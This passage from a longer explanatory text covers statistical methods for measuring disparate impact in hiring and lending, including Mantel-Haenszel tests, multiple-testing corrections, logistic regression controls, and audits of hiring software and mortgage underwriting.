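Within each job, the two groups do almost equally well. The nine-point gap appears only in the bottom row, because 62.5% of group B applied for job Y, compared with a third of group A, and job Y is much harder to get. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses when they look at the parts separately.

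The p-value of 0.005 for the combined data correctly indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but a significance test on that data cannot identify the cause, which is where people applied.

Similar selection rates within each job clear the screening model only if the applicants chose the jobs themselves. If a recruiter steered members of one group towards a particular job, the steering needs its own test, because comparing people within each job would hide it.

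### The Mantel-Haenszel method

An analyst can compare the groups within each job and then combine the comparisons. The standard method comes from a 1959 paper by Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel, who developed it for research on disease. Breslow and Day present it in *Classical Methods of Analysis of Grouped Data*. *The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel Chi-square Test*, part of the documentation for the statistics package lawstat, describes the related test as widely used in employment discrimination cases.

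The method produces one odds ratio for all the jobs.

1. For each job, multiply the number selected from group B by the number rejected from group A, and divide by the job's total applicants. This gives 90 × 160 ÷ 550 = 26.18 for job X and 74 × 140 ÷ 450 = 23.02 for job Y.
2. Do the same with the number rejected from group B and the number selected from group A. This gives 60 × 240 ÷ 550 = 26.18 for job X and 176 × 60 ÷ 450 = 23.47 for job Y.
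3. Divide the first total by the second: 49.20 ÷ 49.65 = 0.99.

Ignoring which job each person applied for gives an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 would mean equal odds of selection. Nearly all of this apparent disadvantage came from combining the jobs.

The method's significance test adds up group B's shortfalls across jobs. At each job's overall selection rate, the expected number of selections from group B is 90 in job X and 74.4 in job Y. The actual numbers are 90 and 74, so the total shortfall is 0.4 people, compared with 21.6 in the combined data. The p-value is 0.95.

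### Whether the jobs belong together

A single odds ratio can describe several jobs only if the odds ratio is roughly the same in each. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for test for 2x2 tables* lists this among the test's assumptions as "no three-way interaction", which here means that the relationship between group and selection doesn't depend on the job.

*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, an article from Stanford University's HAI institute, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 300 white and 200 Black people apply for each job. The tool selects 40% of the white applicants and 60% of the Black applicants for the warehouse job, and 60% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants for the finance job. Overall, it selects 50% of each group, so the combined impact ratio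 is 1.00. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is also 1.00, because the two gaps cancel out. But for the finance job alone, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.67.

The Breslow-Day test checks whether the odds ratio differs between jobs. The analyst first calculates how many people from group B would have been selected for each job if the combined odds ratio applied to every job. For each job, the analyst squares the difference between that number and the actual one, then divides by the variance. The analyst adds up the results and compares the total with a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of jobs.

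In the warehouse and finance example, the expected numbers of Black applicants selected under a common odds ratio of 1.00 are 96 and 104, but the actual numbers are 120 and 80. The statistic is 38.5, far above the cut-off of 3.84, so the analyst should report the jobs separately. For jobs X and Y, the statistic is less than 0.01, so the test gives no reason to report them separately.

Like other significance tests, this one often misses real differences in small samples and detects trivial ones in very large samples. The direction of the gaps probably matters more than whether their sizes match exactly. Mitratech advises against combining data in which a group does better in some cases and worse in others. A combined figure is still informative if group B is behind in every job, even if the gap is small in some jobs and large in others.

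The same odds ratio can also correspond to different impact ratios. An odds ratio of 0.69 gives an impact ratio of 0.72 if group A's selection rate is 10%, and 0.96 if it is 90%. The Breslow-Day test could therefore show no difference between two jobs even though only one passes the four-fifths rule.

Cheng, Liou and Aston, in *Likelihood Ratio Tests With Three-Way Tables*, propose replacing both the Breslow-Day and Mantel-Haenszel tests with a two-step likelihood ratio test, which compares how well competing models fit the data. Miao and Gastwirth (2024), in *The Application of the Likelihood Ratio Test and the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Test*, use a modified likelihood ratio test and a one-sided Mantel-Haenszel test to decide whether workers have enough in common to sue as a class. In data from several cases where courts had refused to let workers sue together, the tests often found a common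 pattern of disadvantage.

### Gaps that disappear in the total

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* how much a combined figure can hide. They studied pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The company gave them records of 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. It had no right to veto the research.

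For each position, a model trained partly on the game results of the employer's own staff scores every applicant from 0 to 1. The study treats applicants who score above 0.5 as recommended and the rest as rejected. Positions received an average of 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to read the ones that the model didn't recommend.

When Bommasani and colleagues combined all the positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants, was 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had also found nothing of concern in combined data.

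The Guidelines, however, address the selection process for a particular job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They flagged a position if a group's impact ratio was below 0.80 and its gap with the most-selected group was significant in a z-test. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, a cutoff they describe as EEOC guidance. Of the 772 positions left to test for adverse impact against Black applicants, they flagged 136 (17.6%).

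Grouping the positions by occupation hid most of the disparities in individual positions. Black applicants for computer and mathematical jobs had a combined ratio of 0.81, but 15 of the 48 positions tested had ratios below 0.80 and a statistically significant gap. Only architecture and engineering had combined ratios below 0.80, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures come from ten positions or fewer.

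An audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), found a similar problem when it compared women with men. Women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of the people employers hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But at the shortlisting stage, the ratio was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs, with p-values below 0.001.

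New York City's audit rules may encourage auditors to pool data that should be analyzed separately. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that an employer can in some circumstances rely on data from other employers that used the same tool. Bommasani and colleagues say that the city's worked example appears to merge all of a vendor's data, without separating positions or even employers. They recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position.

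### How many flags are due to chance

An analyst who runs hundreds of tests will get some significant results by chance. Across 20 independent tests of neutral tools at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

With a fixed reference group, neutral models would put Black applicants significantly behind in about 2.5% of tests, or 19 of the 772 positions. But Bommasani and colleagues compare each group with whichever group did best in that position. With four groups, Black applicants can fall significantly behind any of three others, so chance could put them behind in up to 7.5% of positions, or 58. The four-fifths condition would remove some of these. Bommasani and colleagues flagged 136 positions, more than twice that maximum, so chance can't explain the overall result, although it may explain many of the individual flags.

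The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value cut-off by the number of tests. With ten jobs, a cut-off of 0.05 becomes 0.005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive across all ten jobs at 5% or below.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged results that are false, to 5%. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit of its rank × 0.05 ÷ the number of tests. The analyst then finds the largest p-value within its limit and flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

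The table applies both corrections to ten imaginary jobs, four of which have p-values above 0.10 and don't appear.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | with either correction |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | with either correction |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | with Benjamini-Hochberg only |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | with Benjamini-Hochberg only |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | only without correction |
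| 6 | 0.080 | 0.030 | no |

Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for their main results.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction removed nearly all the flags for Hispanic applicants but well under half of those for Black applicants. Chance alone could have produced the 46 flags for Hispanic applicants.

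Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, about 26% of their total, to the remaining 82 positions. If the models had recommended these applications at the same rate as those from the most-selected group in each position, another 11,513 would have gone forward. The figure is higher for Asian applicants, at 29,320, because many more of them applied.

### What the pymetrics data leave open

About 60% of the applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to be an underestimate, because they couldn't count all the affected applicants or test positions where too few applicants had a known race. That is reasonable for the number of people affected but less certain for the impact ratios, which could be too high or too low if the people who reported their race did better or worse in the games than those who didn't.

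The vendor recommends the 0.5 cut-off, but some employers divided the scores into three or five bands instead. A position's ratio could be quite different at the cut-off its recruiters used. The researchers also don't know which applicants the employers hired.

Some of the 82 flagged positions may share a cause, because the 1,746 positions used only 555 models and one faulty model could account for several flags. Many of the applicants were also outside the United States. Only 16% gave it as their country, while 30% named another country and the rest gave none. For some of these positions, the four-fifths rule measures the gap but has no legal force.

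Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would do the job, so they can't say whether the models' choices were justified or whether a less discriminatory model existed. This doesn't affect their count of adverse impact, because that count concerns only the first legal step. Game-based screening may also differ from résumé screening, so the 10.6% figure isn't an estimate for hiring software in general.

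### When a correction excuses a real gap

Correcting for multiple tests makes real gaps harder to detect, as any stricter cut-off does. Suppose a position has 200 applicants from each of two groups and true selection rates of 50% and 35%. A z-test at the 0.05 level will detect the gap about 86% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 772 positions, the observed gap has to be about four standard errors instead of 1.96 to count as significant, and the chance of detecting a difference falls to about 17%.

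The result for one job also depends on how many others the analyst tests. If a company has a single job and the p-value is 0.01, the gap is significant. If it has ten jobs and uses the Bonferroni correction, the same gap isn't significant, although the rejected applicants are no better off. An employer could even make a significant gap nonsignificant by adding jobs with no gap to the analysis.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction has a milder version of this problem. It removed 54 of the 136 positions flagged for Black applicants. All 54 could have been false flags if chance produced 58 of the original 136, but most were real if chance produced only 19. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

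Whether to correct for multiple testing should depend on how the analyst came to test the job. A researcher counting the positions that show adverse impact across a vendor's clients needs a correction, or the count will include too many false positives. An applicant who sues over the one job that rejected them has run one test, and it makes little sense to hold them to a stricter threshold because the vendor has other clients. But if lawyers search 500 jobs and sue over the worst one, its uncorrected p-value is much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

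The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the issue in *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (2017), a case about layoffs under the federal age discrimination law, which protects workers aged 40 and over. The workers' expert, Michael Campion, found that employees over 45, over 50 and over 55 were more likely than younger ones to lose their jobs. The company's expert counted five age comparisons and argued for a cut-off of 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01, at which none of the results was significant. Campion replied that he had tested a small number of logical age groups and not searched through every possibility.

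The trial judge excluded Campion's evidence as "data-snooping, plain and simple". The Third Circuit set that ruling aside and sent the question back. It held that evidence isn't automatically inadmissible because it lacks a particular correction, and that such flaws usually affect how much weight the evidence deserves. Bonferroni was probably too strict here, because a 57-year-old belongs to all three of Campion's groups and the tests largely repeat one another. That overlap justifies using a milder correction, but it doesn't justify leaving the tests uncorrected.

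### Intersectional groups

In *Karlo*, the court also held that workers over 50 could bring their own claim, because favourable treatment of people in their forties could otherwise hide the harm to older workers in an overall average. Three other federal appeals courts had rejected such claims.

The same averaging can hide harm to groups defined by race and sex together. The EEOC doesn't require employers to compare these intersectional groups, because it reasons that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex is unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup.

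A model can pass the four-fifths rule for race and for sex but fail it for the two combined, though this is unlikely. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a model selects 50 Black men, 30 Black women, 30 white men and 50 white women. It has selected 40% of each race and 40% of each sex, so the impact ratios for race and for sex are both 1.00. But the selection rate for Black women and for white men is 30%, which is only 0.60 of the 50% rate for the other two groups.

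The pymetrics results partly support the EEOC's assumption. After correction, Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black women in 8.5% of the positions they could test and against Black men in 9.7%, close to the 10.6% for Black applicants as a whole. But the positions with adverse impact against Black women received 44% of Black women's applications, while those with adverse impact against Black applicants as a whole received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

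Part of that increase may come from the reference group. The models recommended 53.0% of Black women, slightly more than the 52.5% for all Black applicants, but the average impact ratio for Black women was lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.84. Dividing applicants into more groups raises the highest group's recommendation rate, which lowers every other group's ratio.

When groups are small, chance alone can make a neutral tool fail the four-fifths rule. If the tool selects half of all applicants and there are eight groups of 25, the highest group selection rate will be about 64% on average. Compared with that rate, a group selected at exactly 50% would have an impact ratio of 0.78 and fail. An analyst can reduce this problem by choosing the reference group in advance or by comparing each group with everyone else.

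New York City requires impact ratios for intersectional groups but lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this systematically excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, people of two or more races, and some intersectional groups. Auditors justify the exclusions by saying the numbers are too small for meaningful analysis.

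A group that makes up a small percentage of applicants is often too small to test, but a minimum number of people would be a better cutoff than a minimum percentage. In an audit of 500 applicants, 2% is ten people, too few for any test to reveal much. In a dataset the size of pymetrics's, 2% is about 67,000 people, more than enough for any test in this field. Auditors can also report the raw counts for groups they don't test, so that others can combine them with counts from other audits later.

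*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes that auditors report intersectional gaps beside every gap for a single characteristic, because an improvement for women overall can hide a decline for one group of women. It points out that institutions can do this with the demographic data they already have.

### Testing again every month

Employers that monitor a tool over time face the multiple-testing problem again. If an employer tests each month's new applicants at the 0.05 level, a neutral tool has a 46% chance of at least one significant result in a year. If the employer instead retests all the data collected so far each month, the chance is about one in five, because the tests share data. Using a cut-off of about 0.01 for each of the 12 cumulative tests lowers the chance to roughly 5%.

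Treating every month separately can be just as misleading. If the numbers in the 30-applicant example recurred four months in a row, no single month's result would be significant, but the Mantel-Haenszel test across the four months would give a p-value of 0.04. Combining months this way is a practical way to apply the EEOC's principle that a lower selection rate can count as adverse impact if it persists.

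Adding the periods' counts together risks Simpson's paradox again. In an example from Mitratech, an employer selects half of 400 men and half of 100 women one year, then a fifth of 100 men and a fifth of 100 women the next. The combined rates are 44% for men and 35% for women, for an impact ratio just under 0.80, although the employer selected men and women at the same rate in each year.

The analyst can avoid this by treating each year as a separate stratum, as with jobs X and Y. For software, the analyst also needs to start a new stratum whenever the vendor retrains the model or the employer changes the cut-off. The procedures before and after such a change may be quite different, and a year's average could hide a problem that began with last month's update.

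## Logistic regression and the choice of controls

Comparing people within each job or year works well when there are only one or two things to hold constant. If an analyst wants to compare people who applied for the same job in the same month with similar education and experience, many strata will have few people or none. Ten jobs, 12 months, three levels of education and five bands of experience make 1,800 strata, more than the number of people in the 1,000-applicant example.

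Regression avoids this problem by assuming that each characteristic changes everyone's odds of selection by the same proportion. The characteristics the analyst holds constant are called control variables. The *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression*, written for judges, lists sex and race discrimination cases among those in which courts see regression most often. Software does the calculation in seconds, so much of the argument is about which variables belong in the model.

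### The model and its coefficients

For a yes-or-no decision, analysts usually choose logistic regression, which models the natural logarithm of the odds of selection:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × B + b₂ × Y

Here p is an applicant's probability of selection. B is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. Y is 1 for applicants for job Y in the previous section's two-job table and 0 for applicants for job X. Each further control adds a term to the formula. It uses log-odds because they can take any value, whereas a probability must be between 0 and 1. The software finds the coefficients that make the actual decisions most probable.

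Without the control, the analyst can fit the model by hand. In the 1,000-applicant example, group A's odds are 1, so b₀ = ln(1) = 0. Group B's odds are 0.69, so b₁ = ln(0.69) = −0.36. Raising e to the power of b₁ recovers the odds ratio of 0.69.

With the control for job, the coefficients are b₀ = 0.41, b₁ = −0.01 and b₂ = −1.26. The odds ratio for group B is now 0.99, which matches the Mantel-Haenszel result. The odds of selection for job Y are 0.28 (e^−1.26) times the odds for job X.

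Like the same impact ratio, the same odds ratio can correspond to different percentage-point gaps, depending on the selection rates. To get a single figure, the analyst can use the model to predict each applicant's probability of selection twice, once as a member of A and once as a member of B, and average the differences. The average gap is nine percentage points without the control for job and 0.2 points with it.

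The average difference is also safer than the odds ratio for comparing models. Suppose half of each group holds a certificate. The employer selects 80% of certificate holders and 20% of the others in group A, and 66.7% and 11.1% in group B. The odds ratio is 0.64 overall, but 0.50 both among people with the certificate and among people without it. Adding the certificate to the model therefore lowers the odds ratio, although the groups hold certificates at the same rate. The average difference is 11.1 points with or without the control. An expert who reports only odds ratios could make the control appear to have uncovered a hidden disadvantage.

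### Testing the coefficient

The Wald test divides the coefficient by its standard error. Without controls, the standard error is √(1/300 + 1/300 + 1/164 + 1/236) = 0.130, so z is −0.364 ÷ 0.130 = −2.79 and the p-value is 0.005. With the control for job, the p-value is 0.95.

The likelihood-ratio test fits the model twice, with and without the term for group, and compares how probable the actual decisions are under each version. The statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. In the 1,000-applicant example it is 7.84, almost the same as the ordinary chi-square statistic of 7.82. The cut-off is again 3.84.

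The Wald and likelihood-ratio tests usually agree, but the Wald test can fail badly when a gap is extreme. Suppose the model in the 30-applicant example had selected 13 of the 20 people in group A and none of the ten in group B. Group B's odds would be zero, so the software would keep pushing the coefficient towards minus infinity. It would typically print a large negative coefficient with a far larger standard error, and the Wald p-value would be close to 1. The likelihood-ratio p-value is about 0.0001, and Fisher's exact test gives 0.001. An analyst who looked only at the standard printout would report no evidence of a gap, even though the model selected no one from group B.

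### Signs that a regression has failed

A very large standard error often means that some combination of group and control contains only selections or only rejections, which becomes more likely as the analyst adds controls. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for each coefficient, so data from an employer that hired 40 people could support about four coefficients. Exact logistic regression and Firth's method, which adds a small penalty for extreme coefficients, handle sparse data better than ordinary logistic regression.

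Including a separate term for every job biases the estimated odds ratio when each job has only a few applicants. In the extreme case of one applicant from each group per job, ordinary logistic regression estimates the square of the true odds ratio, so a true 0.69 becomes about 0.48. Conditional logistic regression avoids this by comparing applicants only with others for the same job, as the Mantel-Haenszel method does.

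Controls can also be too closely related to group membership, a problem called collinearity. Suppose two groups of equal size apply, and 95% of one group but only 5% of the other went to a particular set of colleges. An analyst who controls for college must estimate the group gap mainly from the few people whose college is unusual for their group. The standard error roughly doubles, and matching the original precision would take about five times as many applicants. An employer's expert can therefore make a significant gap nonsignificant by adding such a control, even if the gap stays the same size. The expert should report both the coefficient and its confidence interval so that readers can see which changed.

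Logistic regression can also fail when one of the controls is the rule an automated model uses to decide. The warehouse model in the first section rejects everyone with a career break of more than a year and passes everyone else. If the analyst includes that break as a control, it predicts all 400 decisions perfectly. The software may then report an error, or it may give a coefficient of about zero for sex, because the break already accounts for every decision. Either result reflects only the model's rule.

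### Controlling for the practice under challenge

The same problem can arise without a warning from the software. Suppose everyone in the two-job table had applied for a single job, and the rows separated people with unbroken work histories from people with a career break.

| Work history | Group A selected | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 240 of 400 (60%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Career break | 60 of 200 (30%) | 74 of 250 (29.6%) |
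| Everyone | 300 of 600 (50%) | 164 of 400 (41%) |

The numbers haven't changed, so the regression again finds almost no gap. When the rows were jobs people had freely chosen, this result meant that the screening model wasn't responsible for the gap in overall selection rates. Now the career break is one of the model's inputs, and it lowers group B's selection rate because a larger share of the group has one. Controlling for the break removes the effect that a rejected applicant would complain about.

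No statistical test can distinguish these two situations, so the analyst has to know how the decision works and which practice the complaint concerns. Total years of experience may be a reasonable control if applicants challenge the career-break rule, but not if they challenge the use of experience. When nobody can separate the parts of a process and applicants challenge the whole process, the analyst can control for little beyond the job, the place and the date.

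Controlling for career breaks is appropriate when testing a claim of disparate treatment, because the analyst should compare people who were alike in everything else the employer considered. In the table, members of the two groups with the same kind of work history had almost the same chance of selection, so there is no sign of disparate treatment.

### Omitted-variable and included-variable bias

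Leaving out a variable that belongs in the model causes omitted-variable bias when the variable affects selection and differs between the groups. In the two-job table, leaving out the job makes a fair screening model look unfair. In the earlier example, leaving out the certificate does not bias the average difference, because both groups hold it equally often.

Included-variable bias is the opposite error, in which a control hides a disparity because it is related to group membership but doesn't justify the decision. The legal scholar Ian Ayres used the term in a 2005 article on organ transplants. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate it in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* with a simplified version of *Griggs*. Half the employees are Black and half are white, and experience is the same in both groups. The company promotes only employees with a high-school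 diploma, and among them the chance of promotion rises with experience.

If 70% of the white employees and 30% of the Black employees have diplomas, the formulas give promotion rates of 35% and 15%. A regression that controls for both experience and the diploma gives a race coefficient of zero, because race doesn't enter the decision. If the regression controls only for experience, the coefficient is −20 percentage points. The first result correctly indicates no disparate treatment, but Duke Power lost on disparate impact, which only the second regression can detect.

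The example is easy because it treats the diploma as irrelevant to the work. As Jung and colleagues acknowledge, nearly every characteristic is at least slightly informative about a person's qualifications. Even in *Griggs*, people with diplomas may have done slightly better at the job on average. Employers can always argue that leaving such a variable out is unfair, and applicants that including it excuses too much of the disparity.

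### *Bazemore* and the incomplete regression

In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how complete a regression has to be. The North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service had separate white and Black branches until August 1965 and paid its Black employees less. Differences in pay continued after the branches merged. The employees and the federal government presented regressions of salary on race, education, tenure and job title. With the other three variables held constant, Black employees earned $331 a year less than white employees in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. Both gaps were statistically significant, but a smaller gap in 1981 was not.

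The Court of Appeals rejected this evidence because the regressions didn't include "all measurable variables thought to have an effect on salary level", such as differences in pay increases between counties. All nine justices disagreed. Justice Brennan wrote that leaving out variables normally affects how much weight a regression deserves, not whether a court may consider it. The employees had to show that discrimination was more likely than not, and a regression that accounted for the major factors could help them do so. He added in a footnote that some regressions may be so incomplete that they are irrelevant.

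The Court's reasoning about the counties follows the logic of omitted-variable bias. Some counties contributed less to salaries than others, but the government had evidence that Black employees weren't concentrated in those counties. Brennan wrote that without such a concentration, it was hard to see how differences in county contributions could explain a racial gap in salaries.

The Extension Service had mostly listed other things that affect pay, without showing that they would close the gap. Two years later, in *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, read *Bazemore* as requiring a defendant who attacks a regression to show that the missing factors would weaken the disparity. This requirement seems sensible when the employer holds the records, though it could be hard to meet if nobody recorded the factor.

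*Bazemore* was a disparate treatment case about salaries, so the experts used ordinary linear regression. The Court's reasoning about missing variables applies equally to logistic regression. But that doesn't mean a disparate impact analysis should include every major factor in the decision, since one of them may be the practice being challenged.

### Tainted variables

A control variable is tainted if the employer's discrimination may have affected it. Performance ratings are the usual example. If supervisors underrate one group, a regression that controls for ratings will compare that group's members with less capable people from the other group, and the estimated gap in pay or promotion will shrink.

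The Extension Service ranked its agents into performance quartiles, and these ranks influenced salaries. Its expert found a racial salary gap of $384 for 1975 without the ranks and $475 with them. Adding the control therefore weakened the employer's position, although the expert couldn't explain the increase and a fifth of the data was missing once the ranks were in the model. The change in the coefficient can't show whether a variable is tainted by discrimination, because that depends on how people produced the variable.

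Job grades can be tainted too. A U.S. Department of Justice petition in a discrimination case brought by Black special agents describes a finding that Black agents were 16% less likely than white agents to start at grade GS-9 instead of the lower GS-7. If an analyst compared salaries only within each grade, the results would miss the pay that agents lost by starting at GS-7. The government objected that the court had ignored whether Black and white agents were equally likely to have the specialized experience that GS-9 required. This is an omitted-variable argument, and the remedy is to test grade assignment separately, controlling for experience.

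A vendor may train hiring software to predict past ratings, and the employer's expert may then use the same ratings to justify the software's choices. Both steps would repeat any unfairness in the ratings.

The table gives a rough guide for the first legal step in a disparate impact case.

| Possible control | Reason to include it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Job and month of application | People compete only with others who apply for the same opening | The employer may have steered people towards certain jobs |
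| A licence that the law requires | People without it can't do the job | The analyst should check that the law really requires it |
| An input to the challenged model | It explains the model's decisions | It removes the impact under challenge |
| A past rating or grade from the employer | It may reflect ability | It may be tainted |

### Controlling only for the predicted outcome

Jung and colleagues propose risk-adjusted regression as a way to avoid choosing controls one at a time. The method uses all the available information to predict the outcome the decision-maker cares about, such as good job performance in hiring or repayment in lending, and then controls only for that prediction.

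1. Take the people whose outcome is known, such as the applicants whom the employer hired, and build a model that predicts the outcome from everything on record.
2. Use the model to give every applicant a predicted probability r, including those whom the employer rejected.
3. Fit a logistic regression of the decision on group membership and r alone: ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × B + b₂ × ln[r ÷ (1 − r)].
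4. Check how much b₁ could change if the predictions were wrong.

A career break then affects r only to the extent that it predicts poor performance, so a break that predicts nothing can't justify the gap. Jung and colleagues place the method at the second legal step, because it measures whether a disparity is justified. The first step still uses the simple comparison of selection rates.

*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), an earlier version of their work, applies the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011. The decision was whether to frisk the person, and the outcome was whether the officer found a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

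| Controls | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | about 2 |

Researchers call the regression in the second row a kitchen-sink regression. Its controls included whether the officer had noted "furtive movements", which correlated with race but did little to predict whether the person had a weapon. The figures in the third row are higher than those in the first because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed, at an estimated 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people. Officers might have had other reasons to frisk more people in some areas, but adding controls for precinct and type of location left the figure for Black people at 2.0 and lowered the figure for Hispanic people only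 from 1.9 to 1.6.

The same work tests the method on simulated stops in which race played no part in the frisk decision. A kitchen-sink regression found almost no disparity, correctly indicating no disparate treatment. But people of equal risk faced unequal odds of a frisk, with true ratios of 1.6 and 1.7. The risk-adjusted regression estimated these ratios almost exactly.

The method also assumes that a single average describes the disparity well. In the police data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than equally low-risk Black people, but did the opposite at high risk. An analyst could therefore find that either group was treated worse on average, depending on how they weighted the risk levels.

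### When the outcome is wrong or missing

Risk-adjusted regression is reliable only if the outcome it predicts is unbiased. Suppose half of each group would do a job well, but supervisors give good ratings to every capable member of group A and to only 82% of the capable members of group B. Good ratings would then go to 50% of group A and 41% of group B. A tool that selected exactly the people with good ratings would match the selection rates in the 1,000-applicant example, and a regression that controlled for predicted ratings would find no disparity, because the taint is now in the outcome rather than the controls.

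The second weakness is that employers see performance only for the people they hire, and lenders see repayment only on the loans they make. Suppose recruiters hire people with weak résumés only when they interview very well, and nobody records the interview. These hires will do better than the rejected applicants with weak résumés would have. The prediction will then overrate the rejected applicants, and if more of them belong to group B, the regression will exaggerate the disparity.

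The 2018 version of the police analysis checked for this by assuming a hidden factor that triples both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Under that assumption, Black and Hispanic people still had higher odds of a frisk than white people of equal risk. To test whether tripling was severe enough, the analysis deleted 20 variables about the circumstances of each stop from the simulated data. The range of estimates still included the true answer.

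Jung and colleagues later replaced the hidden factor with a limit on the average error in the risk estimates, and searched for the smallest and largest disparities consistent with that limit. The overall result was fairly robust. In precincts where nearly all the people stopped were non-white, however, an average error of 0.7 percentage points could have been enough to reverse the direction of the disparity. That error is large relative to the average risk, which was only about 1.7%.

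Automation solves only part of this problem. An unrecorded interview can't affect a fully automated screen, so an analyst who has all the screen's inputs doesn't need to worry about hidden factors of that kind. But if the screen rejects everyone who scores below 60, there are no outcomes for those applicants, and any prediction of their outcomes is an extrapolation. An employer could learn more by hiring a few low scorers at random, although few employers would want to.

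### Mortgage denials, from Boston to automated underwriting

The best-known series of these regressions is in mortgage lending, and the results show how much the controls matter. Lenders in the United States report applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), but for decades the data left out most of what underwriters look at. Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected the missing details for about 3,000 applications made in the Boston area in 1990. Their 1996 paper reported that lenders denied 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants. After they controlled for credit history, debts, income and the loan's characteristics, a gap of about eight percentage points remained.

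Critics argued that the data contained errors and that the main model left out relevant facts, such as whether the lender could verify the applicant's information. Verification may belong in the model, but it may also be tainted by discrimination, because a loan officer who gives some applicants more help with their paperwork will also verify more of their information.

In 2021, the news site The Markup analyzed more than two million applications for conventional home-purchase loans from 2019. Holding 17 factors constant, it found that lenders were 80% more likely to deny Black applicants than similar white applicants. The public data had by then added details such as the debt-to-income ratio, but not credit scores. Lenders' trade groups objected to that omission. Their objection has merit because, if credit scores differ between groups and affect decisions, the 80% figure combines any unequal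 treatment with the effect of the scores.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, used the confidential version of the data, which does include credit scores. They analyzed nearly nine million applications from 2018 and 2019 for standard 30-year loans. Each application had gone through an automated underwriting system run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration. These systems recommend whether to approve a loan and can't consider race or neighbourhood. The lender's underwriters then make the final decision.

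Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The table shows how the gaps in denial rates, in percentage points, changed as Bhutta and colleagues added controls.

| Controls | Black–white gap | Hispanic–white gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3.1 |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Also credit score, debt, loan-to-value ratio, income, lender, county and month | 2 | 1 |

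The remaining gaps might reflect unequal treatment or risk factors missing even from the confidential data. To test these explanations, Bhutta and colleagues examined the automated systems' recommendations. With the same applicant characteristics held constant, the systems were still 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approving Black applicants than white ones. Since the systems can't use race, the difference must come from something else they consider, such as cash reserves. There was almost no such difference for Hispanic or Asian applicants, so the check explains less of those groups' remaining gaps.

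Bhutta and colleagues then compared the 100 largest lenders. Lenders that were stricter with white applicants tended to have larger unexplained gaps for minority applicants, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.65, and the gaps at the most lenient lenders were close to zero. They conclude that strict standards on unobserved risks explain at least part of the remaining one to two points, and they repeat this finding in the 2025 *Journal of Finance* version.

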